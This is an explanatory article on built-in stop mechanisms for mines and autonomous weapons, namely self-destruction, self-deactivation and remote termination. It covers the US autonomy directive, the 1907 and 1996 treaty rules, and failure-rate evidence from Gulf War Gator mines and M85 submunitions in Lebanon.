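# Self-deactivation and remote termination as safeguards on autonomous weapons

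## Ways to build a stop into a weapon

Self-deactivation and remote termination are two ways of ending a weapon's ability to attack after its user has released it. Most weapons need neither, because a bullet or shell is usually spent within a minute of firing. But a land mine can stay live for decades, and some drones circle for a long time before they find a target. In that time, the fighting may move elsewhere, farmers may return to the field, or the trucks on the road may turn out to be carrying food. Since nobody is beside the weapon to switch it off, either the mechanism that stops it must already be inside it, or a command to stop must reach it from a distance.

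A stop mechanism is any built-in means of ending a weapon's ability to attack, whatever triggers it. States agreed to require such mechanisms in sea mines in 1907 and in many land mines in 1996, and US policy now calls for something comparable in autonomous weapons. How much control this gives people over an AI-directed weapon depends on what triggers the mechanism, what it needs in order to work, and what the weapon does if the mechanism fails.

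Most of the vocabulary comes from two texts. One is Amended Protocol II (*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, 1996), which is annexed to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and regulates mines, booby-traps and similar devices on land. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that the protocol does not ban these devices. The protocol binds the states that have accepted it and, in a civil war on the territory of such a state, every party to the fighting.

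Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal policy of the US Department of Defense, without the force of a statute or treaty. It binds the department's services, commands and agencies, and it does not cover mines.

The directive dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. No update appears to have come out by early October, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

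### Who picks the target, and who can call the weapon off

The directive's glossary sorts weapons mainly by who chooses the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had "a human operator" instead. The current glossary drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference to the meaning. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that states have never agreed on a definition.

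The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. A crew launches it, but nobody picks the particular radar it attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) concludes that the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and then crashes into its target. In earlier versions, a person did most of the flying, and the onboard guidance took over only for the final dive.

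Operator-supervised autonomous weapons can select and engage targets unaided, but their design must let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop" who watches and can intervene. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described the operator as making the final call on every engagement, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use. The same hardware can fall into either category, depending on how a military uses it.

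These categories don't reliably indicate whether anyone can stop a weapon after launch. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target and the crew followed procedures meant to ensure that the missile's seeker would find only that target when it switched on. The crew may be unable to stop such a missile once they have launched it, whereas an operator-supervised weapon has more autonomy but is easier to stop.

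People also disagree about what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes defining the weapon to include the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. On that view, a stop mechanism in the drone ends one attack, but the software that directs the next one keeps running.

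### What sets the mechanism off

Five kinds of trigger cover nearly all the designs, and they make very different demands.

| Trigger | Working link to a person? | Working software? | A person at the moment of stopping? | If a necessary part fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | No | Not necessarily, but a timer and something for it to set off | No | The weapon can stay live |
| An exhausted component | No | No | No | The weapon stops early |
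| An onboard limit | No, unless the design refers the matter to an operator | Yes, and usually sensors | No | The weapon can carry on past the limit |
| A human command | Yes | Usually, to recognize and carry out the command | Yes | Depends on what the designers chose |
| Detected tampering | No | Often; sometimes only a sensor and a circuit | No | The intruder may get a usable weapon |

A clock can trigger either self-destruction or self-neutralization, which Amended Protocol II defines separately. A self-destruction mechanism, which may be built into the munition or attached to it, automatically destroys the munition, usually by detonating it. A self-neutralization mechanism is always built in, and it makes the munition inoperable but leaves it in one piece. The difference matters to whoever clears the ground afterwards, because self-destruction leaves fragments and a crater, while a self-neutralized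 mine is still full of explosive and looks just like a live one.

Timers are cheap and nobody can jam them from outside, but they run for a fixed time regardless of events. A mine with a two-week timer stays dangerous for two weeks even if the war ends on the third day.

The protocol defines self-deactivation narrowly, as a munition becoming inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion" of a component essential to its operation, such as a battery. A battery that a solar panel could recharge would not qualify, because its exhaustion would be reversible. Nor would a battery in a mine triggered by purely mechanical pressure, because the mine could still explode after the battery ran out. The designer has to make the mine depend on something that is bound to run out. The date of deactivation will be imprecise, since two batteries from the same batch will not run out on the same day.

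An onboard limit is a restriction on time, area or type of target that is programmed into the weapon. When the weapon reaches the limit, it breaks off the attack, which is called engagement termination. Directive 3000.09 requires either this or new input from the operator. The mechanism works without a communications link, but it depends on working software and on sensors that measure the right thing.

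An onboard stop also needs a measurable limit, which can be hard to define. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive lets an operator select a particular formation but treats a model of tank in general as too broad. It does not settle whether a lone tank that has left the formation is still part of the selected group. A drone can check its position and the time against its limits, but whether the tank is still the target its commander had in mind is a matter of judgment. Someone has to settle that question in advance for an onboard limit to work.

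In remote termination, a person sends a command that ends the attack or disables the weapon. It is the only trigger that can draw on what people have learned since launch, such as news of a ceasefire or a second look at the target. It also has the most requirements. The weapon needs a receiver, a link that the enemy has not jammed, and electronics that carry out the order, and a person has to notice the problem in time and have the authority to act. Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. According to a Ukrainian intelligence account that Just Security relays, it can work where radio control is impossible and can reportedly carry out an attack from search to strike without an operator. If that account is right, a stop command sent during the attack could not be relied on to reach the weapon.

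A stop triggered by tampering differs from the others because it depends on an intruder's actions. Anti-tamper protection covers all design measures that deter, delay or detect unauthorized access to a weapon's hardware or software. Much of this protection does not stop the weapon. A sealed casing only slows an intruder down, whereas a circuit that erases the guidance software when somebody opens the casing fully qualifies as a stop mechanism.

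The anti-handling device on a mine has a confusingly similar name but roughly the opposite effect. It normally sets off the mine when somebody tampers with it, which protects the mine from removal. Amended Protocol II therefore forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device that can still work after the mine has stopped working. Otherwise, a mine that no longer exploded when stepped on could still kill the deminer who lifted it.

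### When the mechanism itself fails

Any of these parts can fail, leaving the weapon either harmless or still attacking. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its failures leave the weapon harmless.

Self-deactivation is fail-safe almost by definition, because the mine stops working when its battery dies. A bad battery disables the mine too soon, and an unusually good one keeps it live longer than intended. Self-destruction requires a mechanism to work at the end of the countdown, so the mine stays live if the timer sticks or the detonator is faulty. Combining the two provides a backup, since a mine that fails to blow itself up will still go dead when the battery powering its fuze does. Amended Protocol II requires this combination for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and sets numerical limits on how many may fail.

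Designers of a weapon with remote termination choose its loss-of-link behaviour, meaning what it does when it no longer receives signals from its operator. They can have it treat the loss of signal as an order to stop, or have it continue. The earlier Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target its operator had selected after losing its data link. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that, according to Just Security, could also adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, and then identify targets and detonate on impact.

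A military has reason to want a weapon that keeps operating when it loses contact with its operator, because otherwise anyone with a jammer could stop it. But jamming a weapon that keeps operating takes away its owner's power to call it off. No loss-of-link setting avoids both problems, because a weapon without a link cannot detect whether its operator wants it to stop or continue.

The directive does not settle the matter in favour of stopping. Its list of the causes of failure, much like the 2012 list, includes communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and software errors. A weapon that became harmless at every fault would be very safe, but no commander would use it in war. The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level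 of risk by never engaging targets."

### The 1907 rule for sea mines

States had already faced the problem of lost control with a much simpler weapon, the automatic contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, or Hague Convention VIII, dates from 18 October 1907 and came into force in January 1910. Its stated aim was to give peaceful shipping as much security as war allowed.

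Article 1, in the text that the US State Department publishes, forbids unanchored mines of this type unless they are built to become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to ..." The hour starts when control is lost, not when the mine enters the water, so it would not have started while a ship stayed with its mines and kept control of them. The same article forbids anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes that do not become harmless once they have missed their target.

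Each of these rules resembles a modern safeguard. The rule for drifting mines starts a clock when control is lost, much as a designer today gives a drone a fixed time to regain its signal before it shuts down. The torpedo rule resembles engagement termination, because a torpedo that misses its target must not go on to sink whatever it meets next. The convention requires a result and lets the builder choose the mechanism. It also requires the safeguard to be built into the weapon, so a navy could not comply merely by promising to come back and collect its mines.

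The convention is weak evidence that such rules work. A US Naval War College article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since its signing, and that it covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without being touched. The article nonetheless concludes that the convention has shaped the customary law on sea mines. The convention gives no figure for how often a mine may fail to become harmless, but the 1996 drafters supplied one for land mines.

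## Self-destruction and self-deactivation under the mine protocol

Paragraph 3 of the Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 able to function as a mine after 120 days.

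The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1999), the report that recommended US ratification, credits the United States with the protocol's specifications and the original concept of self-deactivation. Short-lived mines also suited the US military, because an army often has to move through minefields it has laid. A conventional anti-personnel mine typically stays active for thirty years, so the committee estimated that the protocol would cut a mine's active life by roughly 99%.

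### Which mines have to stop themselves

The obligation depends on the mine's purpose and how it was laid. Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed "primarily" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. On joining, Belgium, Canada, Ireland and several other states declared that, under this wording, an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, the official register of the parties, lists their declarations. On their reading, a mine that can kill somebody who disturbs it may still fall outside the numerical limits.

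A mine counts as remotely delivered if it comes from artillery, a missile, a rocket, a mortar or an aircraft. The 1996 text does not mention drones, but a drone that drops mines seems to count as an aircraft. Mines thrown less than 500 metres by a launcher on land come under the rules for hand-laid mines instead.

Article 6 bans scattered anti-personnel mines that do not meet the annex's requirements, however well the user guards the area. This is probably because nobody can say exactly where each mine has landed. The National Academies' *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes these mines as randomly distributed on the surface. The user must record the estimated area, the number and type of mines, the time of laying and the self-destruction periods, so a clearance team with access to the records can at least work out when the mines should have self-destructed.

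For hand-laid anti-personnel mines, Article 5 sets the same limits but makes an exception for guarded minefields. An army may lay mines that neither self-destruct nor self-deactivate if it marks the perimeter, has soldiers monitor the area, and keeps civilians out with a fence or by other means. It must clear the mines before it leaves, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees can be used without marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

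Guarding and fencing mines is least reliable as a substitute for a built-in self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism when an army is losing. Article 5 releases a force from guarding and clearing its mines if enemy action has driven it out of the area and made compliance impossible. The mines then stay live, possibly with no one to guard the fence. Whoever takes the ground must maintain the protections, or set them up if necessary, but only "to the maximum extent feasible."

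The protocol regulates anti-vehicle mines much less strictly. Remotely delivered ones must have, "to the extent feasible," an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a self-deactivation backup. The protocol sets no reliability percentage or number of days for them. The mine should stop functioning when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was laid, and the force that laid it will probably decide when that is. Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines don't need any of these mechanisms.

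| Type of mine | Required mechanism | Numerical limits | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, scattered | Self-destruction, with self-deactivation as backup | 10% at 30 days; 1 in 1,000 at 120 days | None |
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid | The same | The same | Marked, protected and monitored minefields; some directional mines for 72 hours |
| Anti-vehicle, scattered | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, with self-deactivation as backup | None | Applies only "to the extent feasible" |
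| Anti-vehicle, hand-laid | None | None | Not applicable |

Neither of the protocol's numerical limits applies to anti-vehicle mines, and this may have mattered in March 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the annual Landmine Monitor report on visual evidence that US forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran. The mines apparently came from Gator, an air-delivered system. Iran is not a party to the protocol, so the protocol may not have governed the episode at all.

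### What the limits ask of the backup

The annex sets no separate failure limit for the backup, but one can be calculated by division. A mine can function on day 120 only if both its self-destruction mechanism and its backup have failed. Let *s* be the share of activated mines that fail to self-destruct, and *b* the share of those mines that the backup fails to disable. The share still functioning is then *s* × *b*, which the annex caps at 0.001.

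If self-destruction only just meets the rule, *s* is 0.10, so *b* can be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.10, or 0.01. The backup may therefore fail in at most 1% of the mines that do not self-destruct.

Under the protocol, up to 1,000 of every 10,000 activated mines may be intact on day 30, and up to 10 may still function on day 120. If none of the 1,000 self-destructs late, the other 990 will no longer function but will still contain explosive. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has objected to calling any mine safe, partly because even self-deactivating mines take significant effort to clear.

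A more reliable first mechanism makes the backup's task easier:

| Share that fail to self-destruct | Intact mines out of 10,000 | Most that may function on day 120 | Highest failure rate the backup can have among intact mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 100% |

In the last row, self-destruction alone meets the 120-day limit. The manufacturer must still fit a backup because the annex requires one in every mine.

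The protocol sets no limit for the 90 days in between. All 1,000 surviving mines could stay live from day 31 until shortly before day 120. A mine with a battery that reliably lasted 110 days would comply.

The limits are also percentages, so the number of dangerous mines grows with the number laid. A million activated mines that only just met the standard would leave 100,000 intact and 1,000 still working after four months. The committee's majority thought little or no mine problem would remain if everyone had observed such a rule for the previous thirty years. The minority agreed that short-lived American mines were a much smaller concern than conventional ones, but warned that such mines could cause "grave humanitarian problems" if countries produced or exported them widely.

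### How a scatterable mine arms, counts down and runs out of power

American mines are a well-documented example. They have no usable power in storage because their reserve batteries produce no current until activated. Delivering a mine starts the activation.

A table from the Federation of American Scientists lists two arming conditions for each type of mine. ADAM, an anti-personnel mine fired from a 155 mm gun, arms after the jolt of firing and then the spin of the shell in flight. The anti-personnel mine in the Gator system arms after the release of a pin and then an electrical signal. Requiring two conditions makes a single accident, such as a dropped crate, less likely to arm the mine.

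A short delay follows, during which the mine lands and its tripwires shoot out. The US Army field manual *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations* gives the delay as up to a minute after impact for ADAM and two minutes for Volcano, a dispenser that works from the ground or the air. In the Gator mine, a slider keeps the detonator out of line with the rest of the explosive train until arming is complete. If the arming conditions have not occurred, the slider locks permanently in the safe position.

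According to the Senate committee, soldiers can set the countdown on American self-destructing mines to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and most of the stock is set for 4 hours. The longest setting is half the protocol's 30 days. When the countdown ends, the electronics send a current to the detonator and the mine blows up.

A commander may be able to postpone self-destruction. According to the field manual, users of MOPMS, another American dispenser, can restart its four-hour timer three times, for a total of 13 hours. Four full countdowns would take 16 hours, so each restart must come before the previous countdown ends.

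Deactivating the weapon early can be harder. The M86 is a hand-placed mine from the same generation, and a soldier starts it by removing a safety clip and an arming strap. The Army manual, *TM 9-1345-203-12*, warns that deployment is mandatory once the strap is lifted, and that nobody should try to make the mine safe again. The soldier then has 25 seconds to get away. The self-destruct feature later makes the mine harmless, unless someone sets it off first.

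Self-destruction needs a running clock, the correct setting, an intact firing circuit, a working detonator and a battery with enough charge left to fire it.

If the mine does not explode, its electronics keep drawing current until the battery can no longer supply enough power to fire the detonator. Pulling the tripwire then has no effect. The battery runs down even if the mine's clock is stuck, so this process does not depend on working logic or a command at a set time.

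The fuze must depend entirely on a battery that is small enough, or drained fast enough, to run out in time. The Senate committee thought this method particularly valuable for cheap mines from countries with little advanced industry, because a badly made battery would only shorten the mine's life.

The designers of the Spider, a later American system with an operator in control, also relied on the battery. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* reports that each munition control unit was designed to fail when its battery does, so that units left behind in the confusion of battle could not threaten anyone later. This design burdens the soldiers who use the system, since the number of different batteries and their short lives became a problem for the programme.

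### When one fault defeats both mechanisms

Multiplying 10% by 1% gives the correct combined failure rate only if the 1% is the backup's failure rate among mines that have already failed to self-destruct. If engineers instead tested the battery on ordinary mines, found that 1% of batteries last too long, and multiplied the two figures, they would be assuming that the failures are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful if one battery powers both the timer and the fuze.

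Because the clock and the fuze share a battery, a battery failure often leaves the mine unable to fire. If the battery dies on the first day, the clock stops and the mine never self-destructs, but the fuze stops working too, leaving an inert mine that still has to be cleared.

Other shared faults could be dangerous. If a mine's clock circuit uses most of the current, a break that stops it drawing power would prevent self-destruction and also make the battery last longer than it should, perhaps beyond day 120. Cold might have a similar effect, because a chilled battery could be too weak to fire the detonator at the set time and then recover when the weather warms up.

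Such a link between failures can put the mines over the limit without changing the result of either test. Suppose again that 10,000 mines are activated and that, in separate tests, self-destruction fails in 1,000 of them and the battery lasts too long in 100.

- If the failures are unrelated, about 10 mines will have both and still function on day 120.
- If a shared fault causes both failures in 50 mines, and the remaining failures are unrelated, the total is about 55.
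- If all 100 long-lasting batteries are in mines that failed to self-destruct, 100 mines still function, which is ten times the limit.

The annex limits the combined result of the two mechanisms but does not require them to be independent, so good results from testing each one separately would not prove that the mine complies.

Age can also cause shared faults. The US Army's *area denial*, an article about keeping old scatterable mine systems in service, describes battery shelf life as only one of several concerns. Solder can break down and grow "tin whiskers" that create unwanted paths for current, and circuit board layers can separate and break the paths the mine needs. Years in a depot could damage both the timer and the power supply of the same mine.

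*NWC TP 7033*, a paper from the US Naval Weapons Center, explains that American scatterable mines share many components, including a small electrically fired explosive device used in every type. Sharing parts saves time and money in manufacturing, but one bad batch could put the same defect into several kinds of mine. A stockpile could then have an average failure rate of 10% even though most of the mines in one minefield fail.

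### What the percentages leave out, and who checks them

Both limits apply to "activated" mines, a term that Article 2 does not define. The natural reading excludes mines that never arm. If a force scattered 12,000 mines and 2,000 failed to arm, the limits would cover only the other 10,000. The duds would have no running countdown, and a deminer who found one would have to treat it as live. A manufacturer could therefore meet both limits even if its mines left a great deal of explosive on the ground.

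The annex also regulates how states design and build their mines, not how many remain live in a particular field. If 15% of the mines in one field failed to self-destruct, the state that laid them could argue that the design was sound and the high failure rate was due to chance. The protocol prescribes no test or sample size for settling the question.

Testing the 120-day limit properly takes a lot of mines. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, a tester needs 29 randomly chosen mines in a row without a failure. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 still functions after 120 days, the tester needs about 3,000 mines, none of which still works. A large producer can test that many (the Senate committee's report cites American tests on 32,000 mines), but a small one may have to use up much of its production.

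No outside body has the power to check the results. Under Article 14, the parties agree to consult each other and cooperate to resolve problems. The US Senate had wanted an effective way to verify compliance, but the committee conceded in 1999 that negotiators had made "only limited progress" towards one. The committee's minority considered it "virtually impossible" to verify whether mines already in the field met the requirements.

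The remaining check is self-reporting. Article 13 calls for each party to submit an annual report, which may cover the steps it has taken to meet the technical requirements. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025), from the parties' annual conference that November, lists reports from 68 of the 107 parties. Russia and Ukraine, which were at war with each other, both filed reports. The conference held a single plenary meeting and could not agree on its agenda or its rules of procedure.

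### Which states the limits bind

The protocol came into force on 3 December 1998. On joining, a state could declare that it would defer the self-destruction and self-deactivation requirements for mines produced before that date until December 2007 at the latest.

According to the United Nations register, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine deferred the requirements for both scattered and hand-laid anti-personnel mines, while Belarus deferred them only for hand-laid mines. Latvia's declaration concerned a separate rule that metal detectors must be able to find the mines. Hungary expressly declined to use the grace period. Russia joined in March 2005, so most of the nine-year grace period had passed before the protocol bound it.

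A state that deferred compliance still had to minimize its use of non-compliant mines as far as feasible. Scattered mines needed either self-destruction or self-deactivation, and hand-laid mines outside guarded fields needed at least self-deactivation. The drafters were therefore willing to accept a single mechanism in hand-laid mines only if it was the one that disables a mine when a component such as its battery runs out. The grace period ended almost two decades ago, and no state can still rely on it.

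The protocol had 107 parties in November 2025, and Trinidad and Tobago was the newest. The Dutch government's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, a treaty database, showed no withdrawals as of July 2026. The parties include the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea are not parties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists those three countries and Russia among the recent users of anti-personnel mines.

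For many parties the numerical limits have little practical effect, because they have also joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct or self-deactivate. Ukraine, one of that treaty's 162 members, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since used newly assembled anti-personnel mines, some delivered by drone. If drones count as aircraft under Amended Protocol II, the drone-delivered mines also have to meet the 30-day and 120-day limits.

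Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026. All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its rules are now the main treaty limit on how they may use anti-personnel mines. Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million of them, according to Landmine Monitor as quoted by Common Dreams, and production could begin by the end of 2026. Under Article 5, Poland could lay these mines by hand without self-destruction or self-deactivation if it marked the minefields, guarded them and kept civilians out.

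## How self-destructing mines and submunitions have performed

By the Pentagon's own figures, American self-destructing mines fail far less often than the protocol's limits of 10% and one in 1,000 allow. In 2002 the Pentagon put the failure rate at 0.01% for self-destruction, or one mine in 10,000, and at less than 0.001% for the battery backup. Both figures appear in *Military Operations* (2002), a study of the 1991 Gulf War by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

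The Pentagon derived its reliability figures from proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines. This is strong evidence that self-destruction and self-deactivation are reliable in combination. If the tested mines were chosen at random, the result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 22,000 would stay live.

The tests are weaker evidence that the backup works on its own. At the claimed rate, only about seven of the 67,000 mines would have failed to self-destruct, so the backup would have been needed only about seven times. Testers could have learned more by switching off the timers and waiting for the batteries to run down, but GAO does not mention any such test.

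The Army warned its soldiers in a 1998 field manual, quoted by GAO, that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines "fail to self-destruct as intended," which is 200 to 500 times the official failure rate. The phrase might also cover mines that explode at the wrong time. Mines normally go off after 80% to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour mine can explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and about 0.5% fail an electronic self-test and explode immediately. But the Army also told soldiers to treat any mine they find after the deadline as unexploded ordnance, so it evidently expected some to remain.

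GAO obtained post-war test records that showed reliability problems in eight self-destructing mine systems. One was RAAM, an anti-vehicle mine fired from 155 mm guns. An Army study from 2000 reported that its dud rate, the share of mines that should have exploded but did not, was over 7% with the short timer and over 10% with the long one. The military suspended use of another munition, SLAM, because it did not self-destruct at the selected time, and warned soldiers never to approach an armed one.

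In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Only one was a dud that could still explode. That is 18 times the official failure rate of 0.01%, but a single dud proves little. Another 24 mines, about 4% of the sample, had never armed, so the official rate almost certainly excludes such mines.

### The mines left in Kuwait

US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. Aircraft dropped 116,770 of them, all from the Gator system, to close an Iraqi-held airbase, protect the flanks of US units and hamper Iraq's mobile missile launchers. The Marines fired the other 864 from guns. The Army reported no confirmed use but was unsure whether it had laid two minefields.

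At the official failure rate, the whole war should have produced about 12 duds. After the war, contractors cleared the Kuwaiti battlefield in seven sectors. In one of them, the American company Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS) reported finding 1,977 dud American mines. That is 1.7% of all the mines used in the war, but the breakdown by type shows that some of the numbers cannot be right.

| Mine | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector | Duds as a share of mines used |
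|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-vehicle | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM, anti-vehicle | 432 | 746 | 173% |

In its reply to GAO's draft, the Department of Defense objected to the last row because CMS could not have found 746 duds from 432 mines. It blamed misidentified ordnance and confused names. This explanation is reasonable, because CMS had recorded these duds as M75s, the designation of a different mine that the United States says it did not use in the war. The 43% figure for ADAM is also hard to believe. Either the clearance teams misidentified the artillery mines, or US forces fired more of them than they recorded.

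But the department offered no count of its own. A Pentagon project manager visited the clearance operation in 1992 and judged its records thorough and accurate, and the Army later used the same data to estimate battlefield cleanup costs. Kuwait paid CMS according to the area it cleared, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate the count. GAO interviewed seven former CMS employees and officials but did not examine the evidence behind the company's figures.

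Excluding the artillery mines removes the worst anomalies but still leaves 1,046 Gator duds, or 0.9% of the Gator mines dropped, which is about 90 times the official failure rate. The count covers only one of seven Kuwaiti sectors and none of Iraq, so the share for the whole war was probably higher. But multiplying by seven to account for the other Kuwaiti sectors would give too high a figure, because this sector included Al Jaber, the airbase where US aircraft had concentrated Gator mines.

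CMS's count of 1,046 duds may be consistent with the official rate. In Gator tests, 1% of the mines did not survive hitting the ground. Of the rest, 3% of the anti-vehicle mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines failed to arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gator mines dropped in the war would never have armed, more than enough to account for the duds even if every armed mine destroyed itself on time. CMS counted the mines it found on the ground whether or not they had armed, but the Pentagon's rate probably covers only armed mines.

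Former CMS employees who had helped clear the mines told GAO that the duds could have exploded if disturbed. They also described what they thought were Gator duds exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and suspected that the desert heat was the cause. A mine with a dead battery should not be able to detonate itself electrically, but heat might set off a damaged or unstable detonator.

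Nobody has shown that an American mine killed or injured an American soldier in the war. The services attributed 81 US casualties to land mines that were either Iraqi or of unknown type. GAO thought that US mines could have caused some of the 142 other casualties from explosions whose source the records did not clearly identify. The department replied that there was no evidence of this.

### The M85 in Lebanon

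The Israeli M85 allows a better comparison between test and field performance, because investigators counted both the duds and the shells that had delivered them. The M85 is a submunition, one of many small weapons released by a single shell, rocket or bomb. It should explode when it lands, and self-destruction is only a backup, triggered by a burning fuze instead of an electronic clock and a battery. The M85 is therefore good evidence of how misleading tests can be, but weaker evidence of how reliable the timer in a Gator mine is.

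*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines the record of the M85, a self-destructing bomblet, for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian mine-clearance organisation, together with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a bomb-disposal consultancy. States that stockpiled the M85 commonly claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. When Norway tested 9,408 of the bomblets in 2006, 104 became duds, a rate of 1.11%.

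Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon that same year. It did not release the number or location of the shells, so the investigators had to reconstruct both. They counted empty casings and the separate base units, and checked the direction of fire, to work out how many shells had opened over a site. Each shell of the type they found carried 49 bomblets. Clearance teams then searched the surface and down to 20 cm, and recorded each dud. The study also included duds that the Lebanese army had already removed, if somebody could establish where they had been.

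| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, the three sites had 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. This is roughly ten times the rate in the Norwegian tests, though the sample from the three sites is much smaller.

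The sample was also biased, as King and colleagues acknowledge. The clearance authorities only had records of places where somebody had found unexploded bomblets, so a shell whose 49 bomblets all exploded would not have been recorded. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the failure rate at the reported sites would be higher than the average.

But this bias is too weak to make a 1% failure rate look like 10%. If bomblets failed independently, a 1% rate would produce six or more duds in only about one shell in 100,000. At a true rate of 10%, fewer than one shell in 100 would leave no duds, so the records would omit very few shells. Failures within a shell are probably related because all its bomblets go through the same launch, which would make shells with many duds more common than this calculation suggests. Even so, such similar results at three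 sites would be an unlikely coincidence if the true rate were 1%.

An error in the number of shells could matter more. If somebody had carried off a shell's casing and base unit before the team arrived, the team would have counted too few shells and overstated the failure rate. But the 17 duds at the second site would amount to a 1% failure rate only if about 35 shells had landed there instead of three. Missing duds would make the calculated rate too low. The Lebanese army said it had cleared three more duds at the first site, which the investigators left out because they could not verify them.

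The result should not be taken as an average for all of Lebanon, and the investigators did not present it as one. They had identified 19 M85 sites, studied six in detail and reached firm figures for three. At the others they could say only that the failure rate was well above 1%. Another clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% at a separate site after a quick visit, but expected a full search to find more duds. In Iraq, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records.

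The M85 failed less often than older submunitions without self-destruction. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* cites clearance experts who put the average failure rate for many of Israel's submunitions at 25%. It is hard to tell how much self-destruction contributed to the difference, because the M85 was also newer and better made.

In the Norwegian tests, self-destruction lowered the failure rate only from 1.38% to 1.11%. The impact fuze worked so well on the hard test range that only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the self-destruct mechanism, which destroyed 26 of them and failed in the other nine.

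Self-destruction may have mattered much more in Lebanon, where about half the duds were armed. The overall failure rate was 10%, so about 5% of all the bomblets had armed but neither exploded on impact nor self-destructed. If the self-destruct mechanism worked as often as in Norway, about 74% of the time, it would have destroyed another 14% of the bomblets, and the failure rate without it would have been around 24%. This estimate is rough, since it relies on only 35 tests of the mechanism, but it suggests that self-destruction could have prevented most of the duds and still left ten times as many as advertised.

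### Why the field results were worse

The M85's backup self-destruct mechanism could not destroy a bomblet that had not armed. After the shell opened, a ribbon had to unfurl and unscrew the striker while the bomblet's spin pushed a slide into place. The slide's movement lit a 15-second delay. If the slide stuck, the delay either never started or could not set off the main charge. The impact fuze and the delay also shared a detonator, so a faulty detonator could disable both.

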